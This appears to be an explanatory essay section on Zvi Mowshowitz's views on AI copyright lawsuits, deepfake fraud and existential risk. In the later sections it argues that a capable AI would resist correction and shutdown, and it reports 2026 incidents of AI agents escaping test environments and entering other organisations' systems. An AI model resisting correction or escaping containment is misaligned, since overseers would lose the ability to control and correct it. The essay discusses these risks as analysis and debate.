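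### The Times's case as he saw it

*Copyright Confrontation #1*, his follow-up post from January 2024, uses the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's breakdown of the four kinds of copying in the Times's complaint: OpenAI had copied articles into its training data, the model contained copies, it reproduced memorised articles when asked, and it could fetch others with a browsing tool.

Mowshowitz thought the real dispute was over the training data. He found the second claim odd, because a model is far too small to store everything it was trained on, though it effectively memorises text that appears often enough. OpenAI seemed to have fixed the other two problems. The Times had got ChatGPT to recite its articles by pasting in about 300 words of one and receiving about 300 more, which did not impress him. ChatGPT reproduced some famous pieces almost word for word, but people had already copied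 those all over the internet.

Even so, he wrote in *AI #44* that the suit had "strong legal merit" and that the Times would probably win if the two sides didn't settle. Two weeks later he was less sure. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought training was obviously fair use, but Mowshowitz said it wasn't obvious and that the court "could go either way". Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on what the copier does with the work and whether it hurts the market for the original. Mowshowitz thought ChatGPT was doing little to stop the Times from getting paid, which was one of OpenAI's best arguments.

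### What he wanted the law to say

Mowshowitz thought courts should ask whether people were actually using a chatbot in place of the original. A model that outputs the full text of *Harry Potter* on request fails that test. He called it absurd to condemn a model because somebody, with enough effort, can get a copyrighted passage out of it.

Mowshowitz didn't accept that AI should be able to train on people's work for free because people learn for free. People pay to read the Times, he argued, and the price assumes one reader or one household. He also put a lot of weight on scale. At an anime convention he had seen a hall full of fans selling their own drawings of characters they had no rights to. Society tolerates that, but he thought it need not tolerate a company doing the same thing on an industrial scale.

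Mowshowitz wanted creators to get paid but was undecided about how. One option was a compulsory licence, as in music, which lets anyone use a work for a fee set by law. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted this for all intellectual property. Mowshowitz found the idea promising, but he would not let a rival publisher print a new book on those terms for at least the first 10 to 20 years, and he thought Nintendo should be able to keep Mario out of other people's games for much longer. Ideally, owners would list their prices and conditions in a central database, with legal limits after some years. He let AI companies train on his own posts for free for now, though he would have liked "at least a little" money.

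### The rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them, according to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta*. The cases were Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, the latter named after Silverman's co-plaintiff. The rulings support Thompson's side of the argument so far, but they came from district courts, and other courts need not follow them.

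The Anthropic judge also held the company liable for building a library of millions of pirated books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 a book. In January 2024, traders on prediction markets had expected the Times to settle for between $10 million and $100 million. Mowshowitz wrote that month that AI companies would soon be unable to keep flagrantly breaking the law and daring anyone to enforce it, and he was right about piracy.

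In the Meta ruling, the judge suggested that a model might harm the market for books by flooding it with competing ones, even if it copied none of them. That argument could still help authors. Mowshowitz's test would miss this kind of harm because it covers only copies that compete with the original.

OpenAI's cases have moved more slowly. On 27 October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the Authors Guild's claims, in an order that Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has discussed. The order let the case continue but didn't decide who was right. Six weeks later OpenAI announced a partnership with Disney, so at least one company known for protecting its copyrights preferred a deal. The Times's suit is part of the same combined litigation as the Authors Guild's. That litigation appears to have still been active in 2026, when Sag filed a brief in it as an outside expert.

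## Deepfakes, and why he set ordinary harms apart from existential risk

By early 2023, AI could also copy people's faces and voices, which copyright doesn't protect. The first deepfake Mowshowitz discussed at any length showed Senator Elizabeth Warren. He wrote in *AI #2* that it captured her voice remarkably well and the sound matched the picture, but it was obviously fake because people don't move like that when they talk. He didn't want to rely on that flaw for long, and expected much more convincing videos by the 2024 election. He was still optimistic about the near to medium term: "I expect defense to be able to keep up with offense."

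### The early cases

*AI #1* reports in a single line that Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, had already closed to submissions because so many people were sending in stories written by AI. The closure also kept out human writers until the magazine reopened.

On 22 May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, with help from an account impersonating Bloomberg. *AI #13* quotes a market newsletter's claim that the S&P 500 share index fell 30 points within minutes, a swing of $500 billion, and then rebounded. That would be a fall of about 0.7 percent, with the index near 4,200, but Bloomberg itself reported about 0.3 percent.

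Mowshowitz called the episode "close to ideal" as a warning because nobody got hurt and the losses should have fallen on people who traded badly on false news. The image wasn't very good. He guessed that someone could have made it years earlier with ordinary software, but that nobody would have thought to.

The same roundup reports a fraud in China in which a scammer used a fake face and voice on a video call to pose as a man's friend and ask for a large business transfer. The man sent 4.3 million yuan (roughly $620,000), according to the police. He told his bank quickly and had recovered about 81 percent of the money by the time Mowshowitz wrote. Mowshowitz had not seen a report of such a large loss from this kind of fake before.

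By August, 404 Media had warned that Amazon sold AI-written mushroom guides with mistakes that could kill a reader. Mowshowitz noticed that the three books 404 Media linked to had two reviews in total, and wrote in *AI #27* that "so far things are pretty much fine" if this was what the scaremongers could point to.

### Why he expected defence to keep up

Mowshowitz thought the crude scams of May 2023 worked because hardly anyone expected them. Once people know that a familiar voice can be fake, they can ask a question that only the real person could answer, or agree on a code phrase in advance. Technology could already show where pictures and news came from, and people could choose which sources to trust. He expected laws to require such measures, and thought the big platforms had good reasons to adopt them anyway. He expected all this to make daily life somewhat less convenient, but thought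 AI would make people productive enough to make up for it.

He made an exception for people who are unusually bad at handling such problems, especially the elderly. They would need automatic protection and a few simple rules, such as never giving out money or passwords through an insecure channel. He had yet to see an attack that this rule wouldn't stop. But Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that having to judge for yourself whether anything is real could be quite bad for people over 70, and perhaps for most other people.

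Three months later, Mowshowitz seemed to take the opposite view. He wrote in *AI #27* that offence isn't automatically favoured over defence, "but that is definitely the way to bet". He argued that the defender usually has to choose first, and the attacker can then look for whatever is left unprotected, at a small fraction of the cost. He was discussing the general question of whether good AI could protect people from bad AI, and his main example was engineered disease.

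The two views are compatible if "keeping up" with deepfakes means limiting the damage to what society can bear, which is much easier than stopping every attack. Scammers are also still human, and one of Mowshowitz's explanations for why people don't do more terrible things is that society can punish them severely compared with what any one person stands to gain.

### Elections, fraud and fake nudes

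The 2024 elections went roughly as he had hoped. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 uses of AI that Wired had collected from that year's campaigns around the world. Half weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The collection can't include fakes that nobody noticed, but a fake that reached enough people to swing an election would probably have been noticed.

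Fraud is less reassuring. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but was convinced by a video call with deepfakes of the officer and several colleagues, and sent about $25 million. Mowshowitz had expected suspicion to defeat such tricks, but in this case it didn't. His simple rule would probably have prevented the loss, since one call to a known number would have exposed the fraud.

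His exception for the elderly also looks reasonable. According to the FBI, Americans over 60 reported losing about $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, up from $3.4 billion the year before. The figures cover all online crime, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

His reasons for optimism don't really help with sexual deepfakes. They are mostly about telling real from fake, and a fake nude can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. In *AI #27* Mowshowitz set out three options. A government could ban open-source image generators, which anyone can download and run, and make the remaining services block such pictures. It could allow the generators and search everyone's private files. Or it could accept it can't stop people from making these images in private, and punish those it happens to catch.

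He didn't choose one of the three options, and asked whether the first really violated people's freedom less than the second. The European Union has since banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban began to apply in December 2026. It will be harder to enforce against someone running a model at home than against an app, and the home user is the reason his three options are so unattractive.

### Getting it right on the first try

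Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, counted scams, influence operations and proving that an online account belongs to a real person among the harder problems in AI policy. His reasons were that companies would have to agree on standards their users might dislike, and that rules against misuse could get in the way of good uses. Mowshowitz replied in *AI #13* that these problems were serious but "clearly on the easy end". He could see paths to good solutions, and society didn't have to "get it right on the first try", as it would with alignment, because flailing around for a while almost certainly wouldn't kill everyone.

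That reply contains most of his case for treating ordinary harms separately. He never set it out formally, but the argument in his early posts goes roughly like this:

1. People could shut down the AI systems of 2023 if they went wrong.
2. Society could correct the harm these systems did by trial and error.
3. An AI more capable than humans may not allow a second try.
4. Methods that fix today's models will not work on that AI.

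Therefore, people should use existing tools freely, and governments should restrict the training of much larger ones.

He had Bing in mind for the first premise, which was hard to dispute for a chatbot running on Microsoft's own computers. The premise is harder to take for granted after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped test environments and got into other organisations' systems, because a company can't stop something it hasn't noticed.

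The second premise is true of society more than of individuals. Banks and families learn from a new kind of scam, but the first victims may never get their savings back. Mowshowitz didn't deny this, but he argued that the rest of the world is still there to learn from what happened.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. *AI #1* defends it by considering what a capable AI would have reason to do. Whatever its goal, the AI is more likely to succeed if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes the goal. An AI that plans well would therefore try to stop people from correcting it, and it would be much faster than they are and easy to copy. Mowshowitz put the chance of humans stopping such a system at zero.

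This is too confident, since it assumes that the AI plans this way and is already far ahead of everyone. But he didn't need certainty, because he wrote in *AI #2* that even a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out everything of value should dominate people's thinking about the subject. He would consider 10 percent great news, because he thought the real chance was much higher. He didn't want a 0.001 percent chance to dominate people's thinking merely because the stakes were so high.

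OpenAI disagreed with him about how to prepare. In a February 2023 statement, it proposed releasing weaker systems and learning from them, so that fewer situations would allow only one chance to get it right. Mowshowitz answered with the fourth premise, that safety methods chosen because they work on weak systems would mostly fail on powerful ones. He added that the company might not realise a new system had become dangerous until it was too late. He expected his own remedy for hallucinations to fail on powerful systems too.

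Nobody could test this premise in 2023, because the AI in question didn't exist. Mowshowitz didn't hold it absolutely. He encouraged people to look for ways around the safeguards of existing models, partly because it might help with aligning AI, so he must have thought some lessons would carry over.

### Free use, restricted training

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect the largest AI projects, with no licences or audits for models below a certain level of capability. Mowshowitz called this "an excellent place to begin". The researcher known as Davidad suggested drawing the line at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, counting all those that went into producing any single number in a model. By his reckoning, GPT-4 was above the line, while GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, were below it. A rule designed to prevent extinction would therefore not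 cover some of the tools for making deepfakes.

Mowshowitz wanted the check to come before training. He explained in *AI #2* that testing a finished system means letting it communicate with people, and by then it may be too late if the system is dangerous enough. In April 2023 he also thought that making companies insure against liability for the harm they cause would be sensible for ordinary accidents but useless against extinction, because no insurer could pay.

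He feared that governments would do the reverse of what he wanted. They worried about near-term problems and hardly understood existential risk, so they might cripple useful products while companies kept developing more powerful systems.

### Where the two halves met

The everyday usefulness of AI and existential risk were partly linked, because useful products make money for the companies that train larger models. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #1* that ChatGPT and Bing had drawn enormous resources into AI and intensified the race between companies. He thought the releases might also do some good, because they had frightened people while the systems were still mostly harmless.

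This was why he kept his ideas about hallucinations to himself. He reasoned that publishing them would speed up AI if they were right and help no one if they were wrong, so "I shouldn't talk." The same reasoning would apply to almost anyone with an idea for improving a chatbot. A week later, though still hesitant, he published his suggestion about rewarding "I don't know."

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, published on 1 March 2023, Mowshowitz did not object to using existing AI for writing, coding, art or search. He was more worried about people building promising applications, because these would attract funding for stronger models. He considered working directly on those models among the worst things a person could do. He also advised against investing in AI companies that might be short of money, but thought Microsoft and Google, whose shares he owned, were acceptable investments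 because they already had so much cash.

Mowshowitz's main advice was to keep planning for a normal life. He told readers to save for retirement, have children if they wanted them, and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. He argued that a normal future might still happen, and that living as if there won't be one stops being fun after a few weeks or months. He compared the situation to the Cold War, when nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation didn't pay into their retirement accounts. He thought their fears were perhaps not so crazy, but that a small risk of nuclear war should not radically change how most people live.

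### The charge of distraction

Many researchers who study the present harms of AI thought that talk of extinction distracted from those harms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, whose authors objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blamed the harms of AI on the people and companies deploying it, and called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices.

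They did agree with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which would help against deepfakes. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

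Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this charge in experiments published in 2025. They showed people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI, some of which warned of catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. It also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government office with ten staff, for example, still has to divide their time between the two.

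*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both present harms and existential risk, and about the connections between them. Mowshowitz would have agreed with caring about both, since he accepted that present harms were real, but he thought governments were neglecting existential risk.

### Small harms that add up

A different objection is that ordinary harms might themselves lead to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could increase other known threats to humanity's survival. In one version of this, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI seizing it.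 Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work and taxes, and each job AI takes over reduces that need.

Brundage had made a related point about deepfakes when he asked how society would solve its other problems if nobody knew what was going on. Mowshowitz quoted this in *AI #13* but didn't answer it directly. The question is a problem for his second premise, because people need reliable information to learn from their mistakes.

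He had thought about gradual loss of control, though. In *AI #1* he imagined something much like Sydney ending up in charge of the future without planning to, but added that this wasn't "the real risk in the room". By *AI #27*, he argued that people who rely on good AI to fight bad AI would have to keep giving the good AI more control, or lose. When *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, he called that kind of outcome the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic went wrong first. This makes his boundary between ordinary harms and existential risk harder to draw, since each step towards disempowerment may look like an ordinary, useful product.

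### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, doubt that AI needs a separate category for existential risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right.

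Mowshowitz's advice to worried readers had already allowed for a nearly normal future. AI might stop improving not far above its early 2023 level, or regulation might keep it out of most of the economy. He considered such futures plausible, but he also thought that a much more capable AI, if built soon, would very likely destroy everything of value. To show that existential risk doesn't need a separate category, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to establish that this outcome is very unlikely, well below the 10 percent chance at which he thought it should still take priority.
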